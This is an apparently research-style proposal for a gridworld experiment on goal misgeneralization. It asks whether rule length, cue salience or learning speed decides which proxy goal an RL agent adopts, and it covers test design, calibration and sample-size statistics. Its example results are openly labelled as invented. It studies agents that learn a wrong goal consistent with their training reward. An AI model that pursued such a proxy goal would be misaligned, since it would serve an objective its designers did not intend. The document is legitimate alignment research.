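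Adding layers for the dish made agents trained on a fixed mix of levels significantly more likely to misgeneralize. Methods that search for levels where the agent earns less than the best possible reward prevented misgeneralization about as well as before. They still found the rare levels that separate the two objects and trained the agent on them more often, which seems to have outweighed the advantage the extra layers gave the dish.

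The extra layers also speed up learning. Under plain gradient descent, the weights on six identical layers receive the same adjustment, so the network's response to the dish grows six times as fast as its response to the cheese. Its random initial response to the dish is also about √6, or 2.4, times as large. Six copies therefore have the same effect as a single layer with 2.4 times the amplitude. Varying D can change which goal an agent learns while the rules stay equally long, but it changes salience and learning speed together.

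The corner maze is less suitable for this comparison. Its input has layers for the walls, the mouse and the cheese but none for the corner, so there are no copies of the corner to add or remove. When the cheese is always in the corner, the cheese layer is identical in every training level, and the network can ignore it and learn the fixed location instead. Agents in this maze also needed more correction, because about 10% of levels had to separate the two goals, against about 1% in the maze with six layers for the dish. The dish's sixfold advantage in the input was easier to overcome than whatever favoured the corner, although the two mazes differ in other ways.

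## How could a gridworld vary one property and match the other two?

A gridworld could separate simplicity, salience and learnability if both goals depended on the same kind of small marks on the objects. How the marks combine would set the length of each rule, how dark they are would set its salience, and extra practice could adjust how fast the agent learns it. This design is a proposal. Its parts come from published experiments, but none of them combines all the parts, and every learning time in the examples is invented.

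### Earlier proposals

The general idea predates the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In 2019, Evan Hubinger's post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ. He also suggested changing the network's inductive biases or capacity to see whether the agent would use different proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit him with the idea of a navigation task with a location as the proxy, which Langosco and colleagues turned into the corner maze.

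Hubinger expected models to favour proxies that are easy to optimise and simple to specify in terms of the input. He wanted an environment where some proxies had these properties and others didn't. Later maze experiments showed that models can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, but the proxies in those mazes often had several advantages at once.

When two goals earn identical rewards in training, experimenters can fairly compare how often agents learn each one. Identical rewards also make it unsurprising that an agent learns the wrong goal, so an experiment that only shows this failure can happen may fairly be criticized as trivial. That criticism matters less when the experiment tests which goal agents learn more often.

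The closest precedent for changing only a goal's complexity is an experiment on 71 people, reported in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), in which some images counted as goals. The number of goal images and the frequency of each stayed the same across blocks. People learned better in blocks where a single feature separated the goal images from the rest. Repetition cannot explain this difference, but the experiment does not separate simple goals from easily learned ones, because learning was the outcome it measured.

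### The rooms and the objects

Brown and Young's 8-by-8 mazes, with squares 16 pixels wide, could serve as the rooms. Their generator discards any maze with an unreachable square. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

Each proposed room has two objects. Touching either one ends the episode, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests, and only one gives the reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, touching a distractor doesn't affect the reward, so an agent could try both objects in turn and would have little reason to tell them apart.

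Every object carries six glyphs, arranged in two rows of three. A glyph is a bar three pixels long, either upright (1) or flat (0), so both versions have the same number of dark pixels. The images are greyscale because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could learn to use one colour channel and ignore another. Walls are solid squares that look nothing like the bars. Each glyph sits in a 4-by-4-pixel slot, so every slot lines up the same way with the filters of Brown and Young's network.

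Rule A depends on one row of the object and rule B depends on the other. If each rule is true for half of the eight possible patterns in its row, then 16 of the 64 possible objects satisfy both rules, 16 satisfy neither, 16 satisfy only A and 16 satisfy only B. Every training room contains one object that satisfies both rules and gives the reward, and one that satisfies neither. The conflict test pairs an A-only object with a B-only object.

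With so few training objects, a network could memorise which ones give the reward. The experimenter can check for this by leaving some out of training. The 16 objects that satisfy both rules form a 4-by-4 table, with A's true patterns as its rows and B's as its columns. Leaving out one diagonal removes four objects, and each pattern still appears three times among the other twelve. The same method works for the objects that satisfy neither rule. An agent that has learned a rule should do as well on the eight left-out objects as on the rest.

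In half of the seeds, rule A uses the top row and rule B uses the bottom row. In the other half, they swap rows. The experimenter also varies which orientation counts as 1. A preference for the top row or for upright bars then helps each rule equally often.

This design also avoids a problem in CoinRun, where a goal could be short to state but require a long policy. Under either rule, the agent walks to one of two objects, so the two policies differ only in how they test the glyphs.

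### Rules of different lengths

The table shows three possible rules for a row with glyphs p, q and r. Each rule is true for four of the eight patterns, so none has an advantage from being true more often.

| p | q | r | Single glyph: p | Exclusive-or: p or q, but not both | Majority: at least two of p, q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
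| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only "and", "or" and "not", the single glyph takes 1 literal and the majority 5. The exclusive-or is:

exclusive-or = (p and not q) or (not p and q)

*Minimal Boolean Formulas* (2011) gives this form of the exclusive-or, which uses three "and" or "or" operators. A formula has one more literal than it has such operators, so the exclusive-or has four literals.

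The first comparison is between the single-glyph rule and the exclusive-or rule. Their salience is nearly the same, because flipping one glyph changes four pixels and switches either rule's answer. The exclusive-or depends on two glyphs, so its relevant area is twice as large, but this could only help the exclusive-or, which is the longer rule. Learning speed probably differs a lot, because each glyph of the exclusive-or matches the answer only half the time, so neither glyph alone helps predict it. This pair therefore needs another adjustment before it can test description length.

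The second comparison is between the exclusive-or and the majority. The majority is one literal longer, and adding "xor" to the language widens the gap by cutting the exclusive-or to 2 literals. The majority would be shorter only in a language with a word for "at least two of". Despite its length, the majority should be faster to learn, because a weighted sum of the glyphs can compute it.

No threshold on a weighted sum of p and q can compute their exclusive-or. Suppose a unit weights p by u and q by v, and switches on when the total exceeds t. It must stay off when both glyphs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must switch on when either glyph alone is 1, so u and v each exceed t. Since t is not negative, u + v also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both glyphs are 1.

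Older evidence suggests that this difference matters more to networks than to people. *Human Category Learning* (1993) argues that a standard version of backpropagation, the usual way to calculate weight changes, "can be overly sensitive to linear category boundaries", and that networks trained this way do not pick out the relevant features as people do. In classic experiments with eight objects that differ in three two-valued features, people usually learned the exclusive-or of two features sooner than the majority of three. A network will probably do the reverse, so the experimenter has to measure learnability on the network instead of judging it by intuition.

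With the majority, an agent can also earn some rewards before it learns the full rule. Each glyph matches the answer in six of the eight patterns, so each has a predictivity of 75%. Suppose an agent reads only p and guesses when p is the same on both objects. In 9 of 16 cases p points to the right object, and in 1 it points to the wrong one. In the other 6, the agent guesses and is right half the time, so it earns the reward in 75% of rooms. An agent that counts two of the glyphs earns it in 87.5%.

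These partial proxies complicate the conflict test. An agent that has learned only p would choose the majority object 75% of the time and look like a weak follower of the majority rule. To distinguish p from the majority rule, the experimenter can pair an object whose majority row reads 011 with one whose row reads 100. An agent that follows the majority goes to the first object, while one that follows p goes to the second. Similar pairs test q and r.

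An agent might also combine the two rules, because "A or B" and "A and B" both fit the training rooms. Neither combination favours either object in a conflict test, so the experimenter needs other pairings to recognise it:

| Objects in the room | Follows A | Follows B | Follows "A or B" | Follows "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only and B-only | A-only | B-only | No preference | No preference |
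| A-only and neither | A-only | No preference | A-only | No preference |
| B-only and neither | No preference | B-only | B-only | No preference |
| Both and A-only | No preference | Both | No preference | Both |
| Both and B-only | Both | No preference | No preference | Both |

### Changing salience with the rule fixed

To vary salience, the experimenter gives A and B the same kind of rule, such as two exclusive-ors, and changes only how one row looks. Contrast is the cleanest choice because changing it leaves the rule and the glyphs' positions and shapes the same. If the floor has a brightness of 1 and a full-contrast bar has a brightness of 0, flipping a glyph changes four pixels by 1 each, for a total squared change of 4. At half contrast, each pixel changes by 0.5, and the total squared change is 1.

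Size and the number of copies are harder to vary without changing something else. Longer bars need larger slots, so the two rows would line up differently with the network's filters. Extra copies of a row can keep the alignment but give the network more places to find the same information. Copies are more convenient when the input is a stack of layers, as in the maze with the cheese and the dish, because the experimenter can add layers without redrawing anything.

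The fainter row must still be fully legible, because a glyph that sometimes disappears, like the line in the original line maze, becomes less predictive as well as less salient.

### Changing learning speed without touching the glyphs

A fainter row is also slower to learn, so the salience experiment has to restore equal learning speeds. One way is to let the agent practise the slower rule before the main training, in rooms where only B's row predicts the reward and A's glyphs are random.

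Suppose a new agent needs 60,000 rooms to learn A alone at full contrast and 110,000 to learn B alone at half contrast. Practising B for 50,000 rooms also teaches the agent to read bars, which helps it learn A. The two may therefore still differ after this practice, even if B then needs only 60,000 more rooms. To check, the experimenter has to make two copies of the practised agent, train one on A alone and the other on B alone, and compare how many rooms each needs. If A now takes 45,000 rooms and B takes 60,000, the agent needs more practice on B.

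A finer control fixes the number of practice rooms and varies the share that are informative about B. In the remaining rooms, neither row predicts which object gives the reward. Every agent then gets about the same practice at walking, and only its experience with B differs.

With both methods, the agent may already prefer B-only objects when the main training starts, because it has earned rewards by following B. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first goal persist through later training, so practice could change the result even if learning speed has no effect.

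A cleaner method would teach the network to detect B without rewarding the agent for following it. The experimenter could add an extra output to the network, train that output on labelled pictures to report whether an object satisfies B, and then remove the output. After this practice and before the main training, the agent should choose A-only and B-only objects equally often. If it doesn't, the practice has changed more than how fast the agent learns.

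The experimenter should not vary the share of informative rooms during the main training. If B's row were blank in some training rooms, an agent that follows B would have to guess there, while an agent that follows A would still earn the full reward. A would then predict reward better than B, and the training set would no longer be ambiguous.

Drawing the slower rule's glyphs darker would ruin the match in salience, though it is less work than practice. Suppose that at half contrast, a single glyph takes 20,000 rooms to learn and the exclusive-or takes 60,000. Drawing the exclusive-or's glyphs at full contrast might bring it down to 20,000 as well. But flipping one of its glyphs would then cause four times the squared change, so the two rules would differ in salience as well as length. If agents preferred the exclusive-or, its darker glyphs could be the reason. If they chose the two rules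 equally often, a preference for short rules and a preference for strong cues might have cancelled out.

### Choosing pairs from a menu

An experimenter could measure many rules and pick pairs that already match, instead of forcing two chosen rules to match. Seventy rules are true for exactly four of the eight patterns a row can have. They fall into six kinds, because swapping glyphs or reversing the meaning of a bar turns some rules into others.

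| Kind of rule | Example | Number of rules | Literals | Partial proxies (glyphs with a predictivity of 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single glyph | p | 6 | 1 | None, since p is right every time |
| Exclusive-or | p or q, but not both | 6 | 4 | None |
| Selector | r if q is 1, otherwise p | 24 | 4 | Two |
| Majority | At least two of p, q and r | 8 | 5 | Three |
| Exception | p, but reversed when q and r are both 1 | 24 | 6 | One |
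| Parity | An odd number of 1s | 2 | 10 | None |

The selector, (q and r) or (not q and p), is useful because it has the same number of literals as the exclusive-or but offers partial rewards. The two rules should therefore differ in learning speed when their length and contrast are the same, at least if the language has no "xor".

Rules of the same kind should be about equally easy to learn once the experimenter has swapped rows and orientations across seeds, so the experimenter needs to time only the six kinds. Timing them at three contrasts with ten seeds each would take 180 runs, or 120 hours of computing at the 40 minutes per run that Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed in their smaller mazes. The total would probably be longer, because reading glyphs is harder than finding a coloured line.

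The next table gives invented results for some of these versions.

| Version | Literals | Contrast | Rooms needed to reach 95% when trained alone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single glyph | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Majority | 5 | 1.0 | 18,000 |
| Selector | 4 | 1.0 | 40,000 |
| Selector | 4 | 0.7 | 61,000 |
| Exclusive-or | 4 | 1.0 | 60,000 |
| Exception | 6 | 1.0 | 62,000 |

This menu contains a pair for each property. The exclusive-or differs from the exception rule in length, from the fainter selector in contrast, and from the darker selector in learning time. The other two properties are the same within each pair, except that learning time differs slightly in the first two pairs.

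In the pair that differs in length, the exception rule has 6 literals and the exclusive-or has 4. Adding "xor" to the language shortens the exception rule to "p xor (q and r)", which has 3 literals, and the exclusive-or to 2. The exception rule is longer in both languages, so this pair tests description length better than a pair whose order depends on the language. Flipping a single glyph can change the answer of either rule, although under the exception rule some flips in some patterns don't.

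Ten seeds per rule are too few to show that the difference of 2,000 rooms is negligible. If learning times have a standard deviation of 12,000 rooms between seeds, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10,500 rooms. Reducing it to 3,000 would take about 123 seeds per rule. The confirming runs should also use new seeds, because the experimenter chose this pair for its close measured times, and that closeness may have been partly luck.

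Even if agents took equally long to reach 95% on both rules, the learning curves would differ. An agent can reach 75% on the exception rule by reading p alone, then stay there until it learns the exception. With the exclusive-or, it probably stays near 50% and then improves quickly. In the main training, the exception rule could therefore gain an early lead that the time to reach 95% doesn't show.

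Pairing the exclusive-or with parity would avoid this problem, because neither rule offers partial rewards. Parity has 10 literals, so this pair differs much more in length, but matching the two rules in learning speed would take far more practice on parity. In a language with "xor", parity is also only one literal longer than the exclusive-or. An experimenter could run both pairs, since they have different weaknesses.

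### Calibration and manipulation checks

The order of the preparations matters. The experimenter first fixes the glyphs and counts the literals, then checks that an untrained network can read the glyphs, and only then times the rules. The manipulation checks are:

| Check | Method | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solo learning curves | Train copies of the same starting agent on each rule alone | Rules meant to match reach 75%, 90% or 95% at different times |
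| Decodability | Fit a linear readout to the untrained network to report each glyph's orientation | One row is easier to read in a pair meant to match on salience |
| Starting preference | Run the conflict test before the main training | Agents already favour one rule |
| Path lengths | Compute the shortest route to each object | One object is closer in the conflict test |
| Accidental contact | Make one object invisible and count how often the agent steps on it | Agents often touch an object they can't see |
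| Retained competence | Test trained agents on left-out objects that satisfy both rules or neither | Agents choose wrongly, get stuck or reach no object |

It is also useful to repeat the decodability check after training. If an agent ignores B but a readout recovers B's glyphs from its network, the agent can still see them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure path lengths by treating each maze as a graph and computing shortest paths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. They count the dish as an obstacle on the way to the cheese, because touching it ends the episode. The proposed rooms would use the same method, with each object counting as an obstacle on the way to the other. The conflict test would use only rooms where both routes exist and are equally long. Running each room a second time with the objects swapped would cancel any remaining preference for one side.

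During training, the distances to the two objects should vary at random, with the rewarding object closer in half of the rooms. If the distances were always equal, the agent would never have to walk further for the rewarding object, and its behaviour in rooms with unequal distances would be hard to interpret.

The rate of accidental contact was about 20% in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5-by-5 mazes. It should be lower in a larger room where the shortest route to each object does not cross the other, but the experimenter has to measure it again there.

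Average episode length is a risky measure of competence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could be fully capable in more than half of the levels and stuck in the rest, which could give a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this happen. Reporting the median and the share of rooms in which the agent reaches neither object would reveal such agents. Brown and Young recorded reaching neither object as a separate outcome.

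### How far will the agent walk for each object?

The conflict test shows which object an agent prefers when both are equally close. A detour test measures how strong that preference is by placing the preferred object farther away than the other. The experimenter increases the extra distance one step at a time and records how large it is when the agent switches to the nearer object.

The reward scheme puts a limit on the detours worth making. Brown and Young used a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. With their cost of 0.1 per step, walking D steps to an object worth R has a total value of

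(R + 2) × 0.95^(D−1) − 2

An agent should walk x extra steps to an object worth a, instead of going to a nearer one worth b, as long as

0.95^x > (b + 2) / (a + 2)

If the agent follows only A, it values an A-only object at 1 and a B-only object at 0, so the right-hand side is 2/3. Seven extra steps satisfy the condition, since 0.95⁷ is about 0.70, but eight do not. Even an agent that follows A perfectly should therefore give up on an A-only object that is eight steps further away than a B-only object.

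An agent that switches earlier may have learned something about both rules. For example, if its behaviour implied values of 0.8 for A-only objects and 0.4 for B-only objects, it would choose the A-only object in every ordinary conflict test but would detour only about three steps to reach it. Two agents with identical conflict test results could therefore differ in how completely they have learned one goal.

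The test can also show whether an agent pursues a goal that it never chooses in the conflict test. The experimenter places an object that satisfies neither rule near the agent and a B-only object farther away. If the agent regularly walks past the nearer object to reach the B-only one, it must have learned something about B.

These calculations assume that the agent weighs distance against reward correctly, which a trained network may not do. The experimenter can calibrate the test with familiar objects by measuring how far out of its way each agent goes for an object that satisfies both rules when one that satisfies neither is closer. If an agent never goes more than four steps out of its way for such an object, a four-step detour for an A-only object shows as strong a preference as the test can detect.

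### Complications from reinforcement learning

An agent has to find its own examples, unlike a network trained on labelled pictures that the experimenter chooses. Every run should therefore start from a copy of an agent that can already walk to a marked square, so that time spent learning to walk doesn't hide the differences between the rules.

Such an agent may then settle for the nearest object, which gives the reward in half of the rooms. To do better, it has to read the glyphs, and a rule with no partial rewards gives it little guidance. But the agent still gets evidence about the rule while it follows this habit, because it keeps experiencing both outcomes. Since exactly one object gives the reward, a failure is as informative as a success.

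Agents might not learn the exclusive-or this way. Brown and Young trained each stage for 3 million steps, or about 500,000 rooms at six steps per room. That would be enough for the invented times above, but real agents may need more. If a pilot run shows that agents can't learn a rule alone, the experimenter would have to teach it first with labelled pictures or replace it to keep the comparison fair.

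A harder problem is that the agent's experience depends on what it has already learned. Once it follows A reliably, it may stop learning about B, even if B would have taken only slightly longer to learn alone. The experimenter should not try to remove this effect, because the learning-speed account depends on it, but it can make small early differences grow. Even if A and B take equally long to learn alone on average, the agent could still follow A in some seeds and B in others because of chance events in the first few thousand rooms.

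Solo learning times may also not carry over to the main training, because an agent that is learning two rules at once makes different mistakes and visits different squares. The experimenter can test for this by training a supervised twin for each agent. The twin has the same visual network and starts from the same weights, but learns from labelled pictures of the two objects and never has to move. If the twins choose each rule about as often as the agents do, exploration probably isn't responsible for the result. If the rates differ, the experimenter would need to check which rooms the agents finished and which objects they touched early in training.

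The actor and the critic may learn different rules, as they did in CoinRun. In Brown and Young's network, they share visual layers but have separate outputs. In each conflict room, the experimenter can compare the critic's estimates one step before the A-only object and one step before the B-only object. This takes almost no extra work and would show whether the agent walks to one object while its critic predicts more reward at the other.

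## What result would each explanation predict, and how many agents would show it?

In the proposed gridworld, each account predicts a clear preference in one of the three main comparisons and an even split in the other two. An experimenter would need about 47 separately trained agents to detect a 70:30 split and about 194 to detect a 60:40 split. Most of the predictions are even splits, and showing that a split is close to even takes slightly more agents.

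### What each account predicts

The predictions in the table are for two rules that match perfectly on the properties not under test. A rule "wins" if most agents follow it in the conflict test. The column on very long training uses the exclusive-or and the majority at the same contrast, because the shorter of these two rules is probably slower to learn. The last column uses two rules of equal length and contrast. The agent first earns rewards for following only the rule that is slower to learn, then trains in the ambiguous rooms.

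| Account | Only length differs | Only salience differs | Only learning speed differs | Very long training, shorter rule slower to learn | Slower rule taught first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Shorter rule wins | Even split | Even split | Shorter rule wins in the end | Even split once the early lesson fades |
| Salience | Even split | Darker row wins | Even split | Even split | Even split once the early lesson fades |
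| Learnability | Even split | Even split | Faster rule wins | Faster rule keeps its lead | Slower rule wins |

The simplicity account's last two predictions assume the sampling argument, according to which the result depends only on which functions fit the training set. Someone who thinks agents learn short rules for another reason need not accept those predictions. Brown and Young also suggest that much longer training might make both salience and early preferences matter less. If so, the preference for the darker row would shrink as training continued.

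Some results would fit two accounts. If agents preferred the darker row when it was also faster to learn, but lost that preference once practice had equalised the learning times, the cause could be learnability. The result would also fit a salience account in which agents prefer strong cues because such cues speed up learning. Teaching the exclusive-or before training on both the exclusive-or and the majority would be ambiguous too, because a final preference for the exclusive-or could come from its length or from the early lesson.

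Even when the rules are equally long, a lasting preference for the rule taught first only modestly supports the learnability explanation, because training does little to change an agent that already earns the full reward, whatever led it to adopt its rule. The result would be clearer evidence against the claim that the order of training makes no difference.

### When the seed decides

If agents split evenly between the rules in every comparison, but each agent firmly followed one rule, that would be evidence against all three accounts. The seed would then determine which rule an agent learned, as it seemed to determine which colour channel agents settled on in the 5-by-5 mazes. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found this dependence on the seed with several kinds of data and call it underspecification.

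Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same kind of split in language models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every training question fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the grammar and 0% if it follows word order. In one setting with 80 seeds, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

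An average would hide this difference. If agents go to the A-only object in half of the conflict rooms on average, half of them may always follow A and the other half always follow B, or every agent may follow each about half the time. The experimenter should therefore plot each agent's score separately. Hartigan's dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used, measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak.

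The learnability account could still hold if the faster rule differs from seed to seed, because some initial weights favour A and others B. The experimenter can test this by training two extra copies of each starting agent, one on A alone and the other on B alone, which triples the number of runs. If the rule learned faster in each pair of copies is usually the one the main agent learned, learning speed explains the split.

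### Why count agents and not test rooms?

If each agent plays 1,000 conflict rooms, 10 agents produce 10,000 choices, but the sample size is still 10. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. Here the treatment is a training condition, which the experimenter assigns to an agent, so each agent is one unit. Testing an agent in more rooms only measures that agent more precisely.

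In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an agent to a single rat and a training algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze 1,000 times would not be enough to describe its subspecies. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 for the difference from a reference value. Treating each rat as one unit gives 0.287, which is no evidence of a difference.

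The size of the mistake depends on how much of the variation lies between agents, a share known as the intra-cluster correlation (ICC). With k rooms per agent, the formula in *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* rearranges to

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of choices by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent choices. With 10 agents, 100 rooms each and an ICC of 0.8, the design effect is 80.2, so the 1,000 choices are equivalent to about 12.47 independent ones. Testing each agent in 1,000 rooms gives ten times as many choices, but raises the equivalent number of independent choices only to about 12.50.

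This error is common in biology. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and studied the offspring. Only 22% of the experiments replicated the correct unit, and 46% counted non-independent animals as independent.

The gridworld has a less obvious version of the same problem. Every run starts from an agent that can already walk, and if all 47 start from copies of the same agent, they share its visual layers and any quirks in them. Each run therefore needs its own walking agent, trained from a separate seed.

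A handful of seeds is also too few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

### How many agents?

Suppose the experimenter scores each agent by the rule it follows in most conflict rooms. If the property under test has no effect, each agent follows A with probability 0.5. If it has an effect, the probability is p. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual approximation is

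n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, known as the test's power. For p = 0.7, the formula gives ((0.98 + 0.385) / 0.2)², or 47 agents after rounding up. For p = 0.6, it gives ((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1)², or about 194. Halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of agents needed.

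The table converts these numbers into time on one graphics processor, based on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's run times of 40 minutes in their small mazes and 40 hours in the original ones.

| True split | Agents | Time at 40 minutes per run | Time at 40 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 31 hours | 78 days |
| 60:40 | 194 | 129 hours | 323 days |

Three comparisons with 194 agents each would take about 16 days at the shorter time per agent, not counting the walking agents or the runs used to time each rule alone.

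These numbers are minimums. With 47 agents, an exact test reaches significance only if at least 31 follow the same rule, and its power is about 78%. With 49 agents, the power is about 81%. If a fifth of agents show no preference and the experimenter excludes them, getting 47 usable agents takes 59 runs. The experimenter should report how many agents were undecided, because a condition could change that number too.

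Running three tests at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the tests raises the number of agents needed to detect a 70:30 split from 47 to 63 per comparison. Comparing two training conditions directly requires even more agents. Detecting a change from 50% to 70% when the slower rule is taught first takes about 93 agents in each condition.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the noise before calculating the sample size. A pilot that small can help check whether agents learn the rules at all, but the experimenter should not use its result to set the split the full study is designed to detect. If 7 of 10 pilot agents follow A, the true share could be from about 35% to 93%. The experimenter should instead design the study to detect the smallest split that would matter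 to the question.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that the stated error rates of common statistical tests are inaccurate when the data violate the tests' assumptions. A t-test on average conflict scores assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly when agents score either 0% or 100%. Counting how many agents follow each rule avoids that assumption.

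Detecting rare behaviours requires larger samples. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs, so a sample of ten runs had about a 60% chance of containing no failures. With 47 agents, that chance falls to 9%. But even a sample of 194 agents would have a 68% chance of containing no examples of a behaviour that occurs in one of every 500 seeds.

### Showing that a split is even

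If 24 of 47 agents follow A and 23 follow B, the difference is not significant. The experimenter can't conclude that the property has no effect, because the data are also compatible with a true share of 62%. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026), a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small to reveal one.

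An equivalence test can tell these apart. The experimenter first decides which deviations from an even split are too small to matter, say anything between 40:60 and 60:40. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a share of 40% or less and a share of 60% or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the split is practically even. The same conclusion follows when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds.

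Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the four possible results of combining this procedure with an ordinary test. The counts below are invented.

| Agents following A and B | 90% interval for A's share | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 33 and 14 | 59% to 81% | A preference for A |
| 24 and 23 | 39% to 63% | Undecided |
| 108 and 107 | 45% to 56% | Practically even |
| 275 and 225 | 51% to 59% | A real preference, but too small to matter |

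Adapting Lakens's formula to a single proportion gives about 215 agents for bounds of 40% and 60%, with 80% power if the true split is exactly even. With bounds of 30% and 70%, 54 agents are enough. An experimenter who can run only 47 agents per comparison could therefore detect a strong preference, but would probably have to report most of the table's even splits as inconclusive.

Matching two rules on learning time also requires an equivalence test. If learning times have a standard deviation of 12,000 rooms and the experimenter accepts a gap of up to 6,000, they need 70 solo runs per rule, according to Lakens's table. Reducing the accepted gap to 2,400 rooms raises that to 429.

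Setting the bounds requires scientific judgement. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves a muscle's force, which a fall of about 0.3 pH units could explain. They suggest bounds of 0.1, so that any remaining change in acidity is too small to explain the loss of force by itself. Similarly, if the gridworld comparison of learning speeds showed that a gap of 18,000 rooms produces a 70:30 split, bounds of 6,000 rooms would leave too small a gap to explain the same split in the comparison of lengths.

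### Analysing rules that do not quite match

Some differences will remain after all this work. The experimenter can then train agents on many pairs of rules and estimate the three effects together. One suitable model is

log-odds that an agent follows A = b₁ΔL + b₂ΔS + b₃ΔT

ΔL, ΔS and ΔT are A's advantages over B in length, salience and solo learning time, and the b's are the effects to estimate. The log-odds are 0 for an even split and about 0.85 for a 70:30 split. The six kinds of rule at three contrasts make 18 versions and 153 possible pairs, which gives the regression plenty of variation. Training hundreds of agents on only three pairs would measure those pairs precisely but give little basis for estimating three effects.

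Anyone reporting such a regression should also report the correlations among the three advantages. The next table shows why, using invented pairs with the same contrast.

| Pair | A's advantage in literals | A's advantage in learning time (rooms) | Agents that follow A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,000 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 30,000 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 40,000 | 83% | 1.6 |

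The log-odds could rise by 0.4 per literal with no effect of learning time, by 0.4 per 10,000 rooms with no effect of length, or by 0.2 per literal and 0.2 per 10,000 rooms. All three explanations fit every row exactly, so even a million agents on the same pairs could not separate them.

One additional pair could separate the explanations. If A has an advantage of 1 literal and 40,000 rooms, the length explanation predicts that 60% of agents follow A, the speed explanation predicts 83%, and the equal mixture predicts 73%. Adding this pair also lowers the correlation between the length and speed advantages from 1 to 0.47. At a correlation of 0.95, the two effects would be separable in principle, but estimating them as precisely as with uncorrelated advantages would take about ten times as many agents.

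When a variable is measured with error, regressions often attribute its effect to another variable, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In some of their cases the false-positive rate approaches 100%, and it is highest with large samples and moderately reliable measurements.

In the gridworld, the experimenter can count literals exactly but has to estimate learning times from noisy runs, which can make length look more important than it is. Suppose that only learning speed matters, that its correlation with length is 0.8, and that 30% of the variation in measured speed is noise. The correct effects would be 0 for length and 1 for speed, but a linear regression with unlimited data and standardised true values would estimate them as 0.43 and 0.46. Reducing the noise to 5% of the variation changes the estimates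 to 0.10 and 0.87. Timing each rule with more seeds is therefore as important as training more agents in the main experiment.

### Is choosing a cue the same as having a goal?

Critics could say that the conflict test shows only which pattern an agent walks towards. An image classifier attached to a route-finder could pass it, and calling the result a goal might suggest planning or desire that the agent lacks.

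The accounts under test concern only behaviour, so they don't depend on that stronger meaning. The experimenter can also check whether the behaviour is more than a reflex, with the detour test and choices among many new objects.

When Brown and Young ranked objects by their agents' choices, they included "reaches neither object" as an option. Most objects scored below it on average, so the agents were not just walking to whatever was there. They also found that some agents' reward did not drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature those agents already pursued.

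The objection still limits what the experiment can establish. A stable ranking could come from a fixed scoring of images, without any representation of a future outcome. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who looked inside a maze-solving network for circuits that steer it towards a target. Similar work on the gridworld agents could show whether agents that follow the same rule also compute it the same way. In a system that plans towards an explicitly represented outcome, other factors might determine which outcome it represents.

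### Do small agents tell us about large models?

A small convolutional network starts from random weights and is trained only on mazes. A large pretrained model has already learned many features, so it may need almost no further training to learn a rule that the small network learns slowly. Differences in data could even reverse a preference. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on sequences in which certain tokens always filled certain roles, then tested with the roles swapped. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had relied on the token statistics and failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary had learned the rule and succeeded.

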